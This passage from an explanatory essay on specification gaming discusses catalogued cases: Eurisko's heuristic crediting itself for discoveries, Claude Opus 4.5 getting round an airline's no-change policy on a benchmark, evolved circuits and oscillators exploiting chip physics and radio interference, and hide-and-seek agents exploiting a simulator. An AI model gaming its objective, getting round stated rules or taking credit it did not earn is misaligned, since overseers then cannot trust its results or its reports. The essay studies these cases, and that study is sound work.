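Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, maintains the other main catalogue, a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples. It opened in April 2018 with 30 cases she had merged from several earlier lists, including the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues. Anyone can submit a case through an online form. Krakovna rewrites some of the summaries, puts them into a common format and decides whether each case is specification gaming. She leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising, as well as solutions that are poor but not clear hacks. The step-counting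 organism, which appears in the other collection, therefore does not qualify for her list.

The list soon grew to 50 cases. An April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines including headings, so it probably contains about 70 cases.

Krakovna has also used the cases to distinguish two kinds of fault. The CoastRunners designers chose a score that didn't match their goal, whereas the *Q\*bert* player gained most of its points from a bug in the game. These faults correspond roughly to the first two groups in the digital evolution collection.

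The kinds of system involved have changed since the list began. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes many publicised cases since late 2024 of reasoning models exploiting their specifications. These language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they can choose from a much wider range of strategies than a simulated creature made of blocks. The study compares models from several companies, which cannot be done fairly using a collection of separate incidents.

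### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

In a much earlier case, this kind of surprise was pleasant at first. Douglas Lenat began developing Eurisko at Stanford in 1976. The program was designed to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in areas as different as set theory and the design of fleets for a war game. Each heuristic had a numerical Worth, and the program also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to Johnson, a journalist who wrote about Eurisko, the recorded creator was always Lenat to begin with, but increasingly it was one of the program's own heuristics.

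In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics the program synthesised quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He and his colleagues examined it "quite excitedly" but could not understand what it was doing so well. By monitoring it, they eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

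They found this kind of trick very hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard written in it. They eventually protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Lenat described an even stranger bug, a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

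Eurisko also surprised Lenat in useful ways. It tried adding a quick preliminary check to a standard function that compared two items, and the function unexpectedly ran faster. The improvement exposed a small bug in the programming language, which its maintainers then fixed. Both here and with the self-crediting heuristic, Lenat saw a better number than he expected and had to find its cause before he could tell whether the result was useful.

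### Help or loophole?

A case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in November 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a later version of Sierra's benchmark, in which the model acts as a customer service agent for a fictional airline. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy bookings, its cheapest tickets, and the agent had to refuse requests for such changes to pass. In some conversations the model upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flight, because the policy allowed each step separately. In others it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The benchmark marked both approaches as failures.

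In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that the benchmark counted as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it. It added that clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic was less approving in the system card, its report on the model's testing, where it called both methods loopholes and described the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, noticed that the company gave its opinion in the launch post but not in the system card.

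Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which got a high score for something its designers rejected, the airline agent got a low score for something that some people would welcome. If the model was gaming anything, it was the airline's written policy and not the benchmark's score.

The benchmark's scoring method made a dispute like this likely. Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have only one possible outcome, so that simply comparing databases could replace human judgement. They drafted each task, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, and revised the instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. This method can easily miss solutions that the trial agent never finds but a more capable model may find later. Yao and colleagues also described full marks as perhaps "necessary but not sufficient" for success, which allows for bad runs that pass but not for good runs that fail. Cao and colleagues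 found other tasks in the original benchmark whose definitions left out legitimate solutions.

Whether the model was helping or exploiting a loophole depends on why the airline had the rule. The wording favours the model, since the policy explicitly allowed basic economy passengers to change cabin. If the airline wanted to charge more for flexibility, a customer who paid for the upgrade did what it intended. Some real airlines sell such upgrades. Luthi and Harrington, in *How to Add United Economy Benefits to a Basic Economy Ticket*, explain that United's passengers can pay to move to ordinary economy, which lets them change their flights. The Points Guy, a travel website, suggests that it may make sense to keep a basic economy ticket and upgrade only if plans change. But if the imaginary airline wanted to rule out changes altogether, perhaps to make its passenger numbers predictable, the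 upgrade defeated the rule's purpose.

Anthropic mentioned that the model sometimes planned to move the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flight. That looks much more like a loophole, because the customer would be able to change the flight without keeping the more expensive ticket. Cancelling and rebooking is less clear. Yao and colleagues had used it as an example of a correct response, but for a ticket less than 24 hours old, which the policy allowed customers to cancel.

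Anthropic thought empathy seemed to drive the behaviour, because the model's written reasoning mentioned customers' distress. Even if that is right, a kind motive doesn't show that the airline would have agreed. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification, which is more useful evidence. The model apparently followed the airline's purpose once someone had stated it. That makes the behaviour less worrying, though it doesn't settle what the vaguer policy meant.

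Sierra designed the test, so it is best placed to say what the tasks were meant to measure. In March 2026 it released a new version and announced corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguities in *𝜏³-Bench*. Anthropic had contributed several of the corrections. Sierra did not rule on the cabin upgrade in the announcement. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

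In Anthropic's own corrected version of the test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the score of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70% to 77.4%. (A footnote elsewhere in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%.) Anthropic had fixed several kinds of error, so the increase doesn't measure how often Opus 4.5 used the disputed methods. But the two models had scored almost the same on the original tasks, where the test's errors lowered the better model's score more, so a surprising failure can be a reason to check the test for mistakes.

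### What the catalogues can prove

The two catalogues show that specification gaming can surprise competent people and has done so with many kinds of system. They contain dozens of well-documented cases, and one would be enough to refute the claim that careful designers always foresee what their objectives reward.

However, the catalogues can't show how often such behaviour happens. Seventy cases would be alarming if researchers had looked at a thousand runs, but much less so if they had looked at a hundred million, and nobody knows how many they looked at. The catalogues also overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases more than once. The number of entries also depends partly on publicity. A commenter on the post *Specification gaming examples in AI* wrote that recent attention had brought the list a number of new submissions. A burst of new entries may therefore mean only that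 more people have heard of the submission form.

Many surprises are never catalogued. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why they rarely appear in academic papers. Many scientists think subjective reactions don't belong there, the surprising behaviour often had nothing to do with the research question, and papers usually present only the final, successful experiments. Researchers may also fail to see that a result is interesting. Carole Knibbe mentioned to a colleague that the size of her simulated genomes, including their non-coding parts, varied with their mutation rates, but she called this trivial. The colleague told her it was a scoop, and the finding led to a new line of research.

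Behaviour that surprises nobody is even less likely to appear in Krakovna's list, because it doesn't make a good story. She thinks the list became popular partly because the examples are fun to read. An agent that forgets to ask for confirmation before processing a refund is less fun to read about than a burning boat going in circles. If nobody notices that a system is gaming its objective, nobody can submit the case.

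These gaps make surprise look like a more reliable warning than it is. Krakovna deliberately excludes surprising successes, so her list has no false alarms. Unnoticed gaming can't get onto either list and unsurprising gaming rarely does, so the lists contain hardly any misses. Someone who knew only her list might conclude that surprise nearly always means gaming and that gaming nearly always causes surprise. The digital evolution collection does include surprising successes, but its editors chose the stories, so the proportion of good and bad surprises reflects their taste. Their impression, based on a lot of experience rather than a count, is that the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

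Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, or even measuring physiological signals while they work. A survey would help, but it would miss whatever the researchers had failed to notice. The alternative is to inspect every run in a fixed set, as Cao and colleagues did with their three models. This gives an actual rate of violations, but only for those tasks and for the kinds of violation the inspectors thought to look for.

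### Learning from past surprises

A list of cases can be useful even if it doesn't show how often they occur. A doctor can learn to recognise a rare disease from case reports alone, and a designer who has read about the jumping creatures may think harder before rewarding height. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce. They recommend an adversarial mindset, in which designers look for ways a system could exploit their choices.

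Krakovna argues that many examples are harder to dismiss than one. People who hear of a single example tend to reply that the designer should simply have closed that loophole. This reply is less convincing after fifty examples, because each loophole may seem obvious in hindsight, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have thought of them all.

If designers learn from the catalogues, some gaming will stop surprising them. Surprise will then alert them to it less often, but they will need that warning less because they can test for the behaviour directly.

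Knowing about an earlier surprise does not always prevent a similar one. In 1994, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk or slither. They evolved into tall, rigid shapes that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Krcah was building on Sims's work when he tried to breed jumpers, but his creatures also scored by falling over. Sims's experience did not help him choose a score that would prevent this. Lehman and colleagues also make a less ambitious recommendation, to look regularly at what simulated solutions actually do, which is how Krcah discovered the problem.

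## Evolved circuits that worked for unknown reasons

Krcah found out what his jumping creatures were doing by watching them. Watching is less useful when a system does what its designer asked for but works in an unexpected way internally. The best-known example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. It gave the right answers, but Thompson could not explain how it worked.

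### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry the user can rearrange after manufacture. It contains a grid of small cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation, such as outputting 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of bits in the chip's memory sets every cell's operation and connections, so loading a different string produces a different physical circuit.

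In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) described using a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Configuring those 100 cells took 1,800 bits. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, a regular pulse that keeps the parts of a circuit in step, or with timing components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, so the circuit had to time these slow tones using only very fast parts, which many people thought was impossible.

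He searched for a circuit with a genetic algorithm, a standard method in digital evolution. It began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the result. The best string passed into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, the algorithm picked parents with a bias towards high scores, often spliced two together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

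During each burst, an instrument added up the output voltage over time to give a single reading. The score, or fitness, was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, such circuits got slightly different readings for the two tones, and the search could not get past these useless circuits.

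The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. An oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes, recorded the progress. After 220 generations the best circuit was still mostly copying its input. By generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and after that the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

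### Cells that should not have mattered

Digital designers treat each cell as a logic gate whose output is either 0 or 1. The cell is made of transistors whose voltages can also take values in between, and designers follow rules that keep those values from affecting the result. Thompson had left the rules out to see whether the search could use the chip's physics. He expected an unconventional circuit but had no particular mechanism in mind.

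To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half the cells and wires. A program then "clamped" cells at random, fixing their outputs at 0 or 1, and left each clamp in place if performance did not suffer. He checked the less clear cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to stay unclamped.

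Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them. He suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson also tested the circuit outside the temperature range it had evolved in, about 5°C either side of 31°C. He heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases the output became unsteady for one of the tones. He wrote that this was not surprising, because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which varies with temperature.

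When he loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%. But another member of the final population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

### What later analysis explained

Retellings have exaggerated how strange the circuit was. In one common version, five cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, but the circuit stopped working if their power was removed. Thompson fixed the cells' outputs and did not cut their power. For the unconnected cells in one corner, this caused only stray pulses or a small delay. Fixing the output of one other cell severely impaired the circuit, but two working connections ran through that cell. Another claim is that no human engineer could have built the circuit with so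 few cells. Thompson thought a human design would need much more silicon, but he admitted that such assertions are "always open to attack from genius designers".

Davidson wrote in the *New Scientist* report *Creatures from primordial silicone* that Thompson did not know how his circuit worked. That was fair at the time, but Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later explained a good deal of how the tone discriminator worked. The report opens with a circuit that distinguishes the spoken words "go" and "stop", whereas the 1996 experiment used only tones.

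Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit's output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. In effect, the circuit measured how long the input had been high, which was 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Yet every loop in the circuit settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and the output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again. The circuit therefore responded to the length of a period in which it appeared to do nothing. They found this hard to believe, so they monitored its power consumption, examined its internal signals and built a detector for very short pulses, but they found no activity during that period.

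They could explain most of what happened next. The length of the high period changed how one part of the circuit began to oscillate afterwards, and the other parts turned this difference into a steady output. The delays on the connections between the parts were crucial, and the mysterious cells all lay on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

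Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the circuit, while inactive, kept any trace of how long the input had been high. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attributed the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which is the small, unwanted capacity of ordinary circuit parts to store charge. The effect did not appear in simulation or when Thompson and Layzell rebuilt the circuit from separate components.

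Even this partial explanation helped Thompson and Layzell judge whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with loops like these could work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, and a five-second test would probably not reveal the danger. But this circuit returned to the same stable state whenever its input went high, so they considered such a failure highly unlikely, even though they didn't know how the timing worked.

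According to Discover magazine, Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey argued that because nobody can analyse how evolved robots work, people will eventually be pushed towards regarding them as conscious. Thompson disagreed. Later work on the tone discriminator suggests that evolved systems are easier to analyse than Harvey supposed.

Thompson's basic result has held up. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported that repeating his experiment on a current chip produced a new tone discriminator.

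### The evolved radio

Layzell's own experiments produced a different kind of surprise. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats regularly, 25,000 times a second. It had to use ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally provide the timing. He built a board with programmable switches that could connect the transistors in many ways, and a genetic algorithm chose the switch settings.

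Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so at first the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore decided to reward a strong output signal even if it was only noise. For measured frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so it rewards a steady signal. At 60 Hz or below, only the strength counted.

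Layzell had already taken two precautions against misleading scores. The 60 Hz limit kept 50 Hz hum from the British mains supply from being counted as oscillation. He also measured frequency with a dedicated converter to avoid aliasing, in which an instrument samples a fast signal too rarely and records it as a slower one. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reported evolved circuits that seemed to reach their target frequency because of aliasing but were oscillating at a multiple of it.

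Of Layzell's 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits generated no signal of their own and had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

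Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, wrote that the circuit had "stunned engineers" by turning itself into a radio receiver. The word "radio" overstates what the circuit did, which was pick up interference from office computers. Layzell told Salon in *When machines breed* (2004) that his reaction was "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a common problem in an original way.

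Judged as an oscillator, the radio was a plain case of specification gaming. But Bird and Layzell were also interested in how animals evolve new senses, and for that purpose it was a success, because it detected radio waves without anyone having planned for it to. They argued that a simulation could not have produced it, because programmers have to decide in advance which parts of the environment a simulated circuit can detect.

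### Surprise at behaviour and surprise at mechanism

Thompson's circuit produced the output he wanted, but the mechanism, the physical process behind that output, was surprising. With the radio, the surprise was in the behaviour. Its output looked right only because the score reduced it to a few numbers, and anyone who saw the whole signal could tell that it was wrong.

Layzell discovered the problem just by looking more closely at the output, but Thompson could not have learned from his circuit's output at a steady temperature that seemingly unconnected cells affected it. Designers are surprised by a mechanism only if they examine how the device works, and they have little reason to do so when it performs as intended.

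When a mechanism surprises its designers, that is a warning that it may depend on conditions nobody has stated. If every test takes place in the same laboratory, a circuit that relies on something in that laboratory will do as well as one that doesn't. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they were using it as a path to ground, so they would appear to work whenever anyone measured them. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware, told Salon about similar cases in which researchers had powered circuits through a faulty wire, and fixing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

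A strange mechanism does not prove that a circuit is fragile, and ordinary designs also depend on their surroundings. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. It gave no measurable output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. It took a test on other chips to show that the evolved circuit was far more fragile than the hand-made one.

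Engineers disagree about how much it matters why a circuit works. Lohn described one school that is happy with any black box that does "X, Y and Z", and another that needs to understand what is in the box. He leaned towards the first, and admitted that he couldn't really help the second because he often didn't know what was in there. Accepting a black box seems reasonable if X, Y and Z include every condition it will have to work in. But someone has to list those conditions before knowing what the device depends on, and they wouldn't think to include an unexpected one, such as an oscillator's dependence on a soldering iron.

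### Adding the missing conditions

Thompson responded by proposing, at the end of the 1996 paper, to score every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He reported the follow-up in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Whitley and colleagues, he called the apparatus the Evolvatron.

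*On Evolvable Hardware*, by Gordon and Bentley, describes Thompson's follow-up experiment. Thompson listed conditions that affected the first circuit, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, nearby electronics and position on the chip, and set limits for them. He then further evolved the final population from the first experiment on five chips kept at those limits. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

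Thompson's surprise had led to a better specification, which added the conditions in which the circuit had to distinguish the two tones. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would now lose points on the others, so Thompson did not have to identify the peculiarity or forbid its use. This helped because he and Layzell never fully explained the peculiarity behind the original circuit's timing.

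Thompson acknowledged that he could not expose circuits to every combination of operating conditions, and he was relying on general solutions being easier to evolve than specialised ones. Gordon and Bentley noted that a comparable approach had failed for another researcher, Miller, who varied the test inputs instead of the operating conditions. Bird and Layzell pointed out that constraining the search makes circuits easier to understand but gives up any advantages of unconventional designs.

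Stoica and colleagues found that transistor circuits evolved on real hardware might not work in simulation. Gordon and Bentley reported that the team began evaluating some circuits in each generation on hardware and others in a simulator, which favoured designs that worked in both. The team also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to look for physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

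## New strategies in games

The rules of a board game can be listed in full, whereas Thompson could not list every condition that his circuit depended on. A program that wins at Go within the rules has done what its designers wanted, however odd its moves look. Board games have therefore produced many false alarms, in which moves that astonished experts turned out to be good.

### TD-Gammon's opening moves

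*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Backgammon players roll dice to race their checkers along a track of 24 points, and landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. The network estimated the likely result of any position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, training shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Nobody told the network which moves were good, although the stronger versions received some hand-designed information about the board.

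For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, exposes the checker but builds a strong position if the opponent misses it. TD-Gammon rated it below moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis. A few top players tried the new move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

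The analysis was a rollout, in which a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. TD-Gammon played both sides, so errors in its play could in principle have skewed the results toward the moves it already favored. Tesauro acknowledged that an imperfect program might produce inaccurate rollouts, but reported that experts had found rollouts reliable for most positions even with much weaker programs. The tournament successes are useful further evidence because people played those games.

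TD-Gammon also recommended an alternative to a move that nobody had questioned. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that looked obvious. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended playing half of the roll differently, advancing two rear checkers to a point that experts considered a worse defensive position. Its rollout estimated the improvement at nearly a tenth of a point per game, and most experts accepted the result.

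Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of the program's games and thought its judgement in complex positions was far better than his own. But he found its technique imperfect in some simpler positions, where a person could calculate the better play. A surprising move in those positions was therefore more likely to be a mistake.

Tesauro also warned that in games without dice, a program learning by self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". An expert surprised by such a strategy would be right to worry only about how well the program plays, and could test that by playing against the program.

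### Move 37

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Many of its moves looked familiar, which is partly why the result caused so little alarm, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*. Its next opponent, Lee Sedol, had won 18 international titles. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, he initially predicted that he would win in a landslide.

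AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone towards the right of the board with few others nearby. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui also found it odd at first but soon decided it was beautiful.

AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human player would choose that move at about 1 in 10,000. David Silver, who led the project, said the program had still calculated that the move was likely to succeed, based on what it had learned from millions of games against itself.

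A probability of 1 in 10,000 is a Shannon surprise of about 13.3 bits, but it applies to one particular move, and many other moves may be just as unlikely. After 36 moves, a Go board still has about 325 empty points. If 300 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human player would choose one of the 300 about 3% of the time, or roughly once in 33 turns. The true share is probably lower, since many of the points would be even less likely. Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, which also had a probability of 1 in 10,000, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*. A commenter on the forum post *What was so great about move 37* mentioned another well-known game in which Lee used a pattern usually associated with beginners.

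The move broke a rule that good players believed in, which matters more than the number. Fan Hui told Google Arts & Culture that the move went "against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it.

Opinion soon turned in favour of move 37. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind and was surely creative. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

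Winning the game doesn't prove that the move was good, because AlphaGo might have won without it. Human players' later improvement is better evidence that the programs' unfamiliar style was sound in general. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, reports that the quality of moves in human Go games had been fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. The improvement probably came from studying the programs, because Korean players without access to them during their army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

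Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, shows that an expert can mistake a machine's unexpectedly good play for cheating. In the second game of their 1997 match, the computer built a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, this astonished Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years.

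### Why surprise is weak evidence in board games

The designer of a Go program wants it to win under the rules and trains it on whether it won, so the designer would reject very few strategies that win legally. An expert's surprise at a move may be a reason to check whether the move is good, but a good move needs no separate check for whether it is acceptable. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to play only moves that its overseers could foresee, AlphaGo would not have played move 37 and would have been no safer.

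Old games also have the advantage that generations of players have found the loopholes in their rules. Go, for instance, forbids the immediate recapture that would let two players take the same stones back and forth forever. A designer who invents a new training environment has to find such loopholes alone.

Even in a board game, a legal win can be unwelcome if the designers care about something outside the rules. Lehman and colleagues describe a student tournament for a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won by choosing squares so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed. The rules allowed these moves, but the students presumably wanted to find the best player. Nothing comparable could have happened in AlphaGo's match against Lee, because they played on a wooden board with 361 points.

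### Predicting a stronger player

There is a more general reason to expect surprising moves from a good player. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people could not foresee what minds much cleverer than their own would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed this idea in *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, using chess as his main example.

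Suppose you are about to play chess against Kasparov. If you could predict every move he would make, you could use those moves yourself and play at least as well as he does. You aren't that good, so you can't predict his moves. But you can be very confident that he will win, because you know that he is trying to win and is very good at it.

Uncertainty about the moves does not by itself produce this confidence. If a device chose moves at random, with the same probabilities you would give to Kasparov's moves, you would be just as unsure about each move, but you would expect the device to play much worse.

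Suppose that on each of 40 turns you can narrow Kasparov's choice to four moves, each with a probability of 1/4. Each move then has a Shannon surprise of 2 bits, and the whole sequence has 80 bits, which is what you should expect from either Kasparov or the device. If you give Kasparov a 99% chance of winning, his victory has a surprise of only 0.014 bits. His defeat would have 6.6 bits, far fewer than the sequence of moves, but you would learn much more from it. You might conclude that he was ill, that he was losing on purpose or that you were playing someone else.

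A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested subtracting the surprise you expected from the surprise you got:

excess surprise = −log₂ p(observed move) − average surprise expected in advance

This averages zero over many moves if the observer's probabilities are accurate. In the Kasparov example, it is zero whenever the move is one of your four. If the average stays well above zero, the observer was too confident about what the player would do. The experts who watched AlphaGo were probably in this position. They learned that their model of good Go was incomplete, not that the program was doing something wrong.

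Yudkowsky also asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G. A weak player predicting either man's next move can only choose the best move they can find, so they will make the same guess for both. Their belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only their prediction of who will win. Lee's match fits this argument, because he expected an easy victory and lost the first three games, and those results were much better evidence of AlphaGo's strength than the strangeness of any one move.

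The prediction about the outcome depends on the player having a reasonable starting position, since even an excellent chess program may lose to an amateur if it starts without its queen. The observer also has to know the player's goal and what the player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock over the board. People can enjoy a surprising chess move partly because its effects stay within the game.

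The most awkward condition is that the outcome must be the one the designer cares about. Someone who knew that OpenAI's boat was good at scoring points could have predicted its high score without suspecting that it would abandon the race. An expected result is therefore reassuring in Go, where designers want the win itself, but much less so when the result is only a stand-in for what they want. In that case, designers may need to pay attention to surprising moves after all.

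### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI encountered this problem with simulated agents that played hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition would lead agents to discover useful skills without direct rewards for them. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

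At each step, the hiders received −1 if a seeker could see any of them and +1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of a game's 240 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team received these rewards. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Yet the teams went through six distinct strategies as they adapted to each other.

| Strategy | Games played by then | What the designers expected |
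|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training | Predicted |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | About 25 million | Predicted |
| Seekers climb into the forts using ramps | About 100 million | Did not surprise them |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million | Did not surprise them, and they thought it would be the last stage |
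| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million | Surprised them |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million | Surprised them, as a further stage they had not expected |

Some of the evidence for what the designers expected comes from interviews with team members in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Bowen Baker told the magazine that the team had not expected the riding, which they called box surfing, to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

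Box surfing worked because the agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do so whether or not they were standing on the ground. An agent that held on to the box beneath it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it, which a person standing on a crate can't do. In *Emergent tool use*, a post about the project, OpenAI acknowledged that the team had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. The last strategy, locking the boxes, did not exploit the simulator, but the hiders needed it only because the seekers had learned to box surf.

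Packt Hub lists other tricks the agents found, based on OpenAI's account. Some hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly unless the designers penalised them for leaving the area. In the final version, the designers took 10 points from agents that went too far outside.

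Baker and colleagues presented box surfing as the fifth stage of an impressive progression in tool use, but later listed it among "unwanted behaviors" that exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to show that competition keeps producing new strategies or to teach agents skills that would work in the physical world. Using a ramp to get over a wall serves both aims, but surfing serves only the first because it relies on something that only happens in the simulator.

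The game's result could not settle which description was right, because the team did not especially care who won. Skilled seekers do find the hiders more often, as the argument about stronger players implies, but they earn the same reward whether they climb a ramp or surf. The team's surprise at the method was useful because it led them to a question about the simulator that they could not have reached from the rewards alone.

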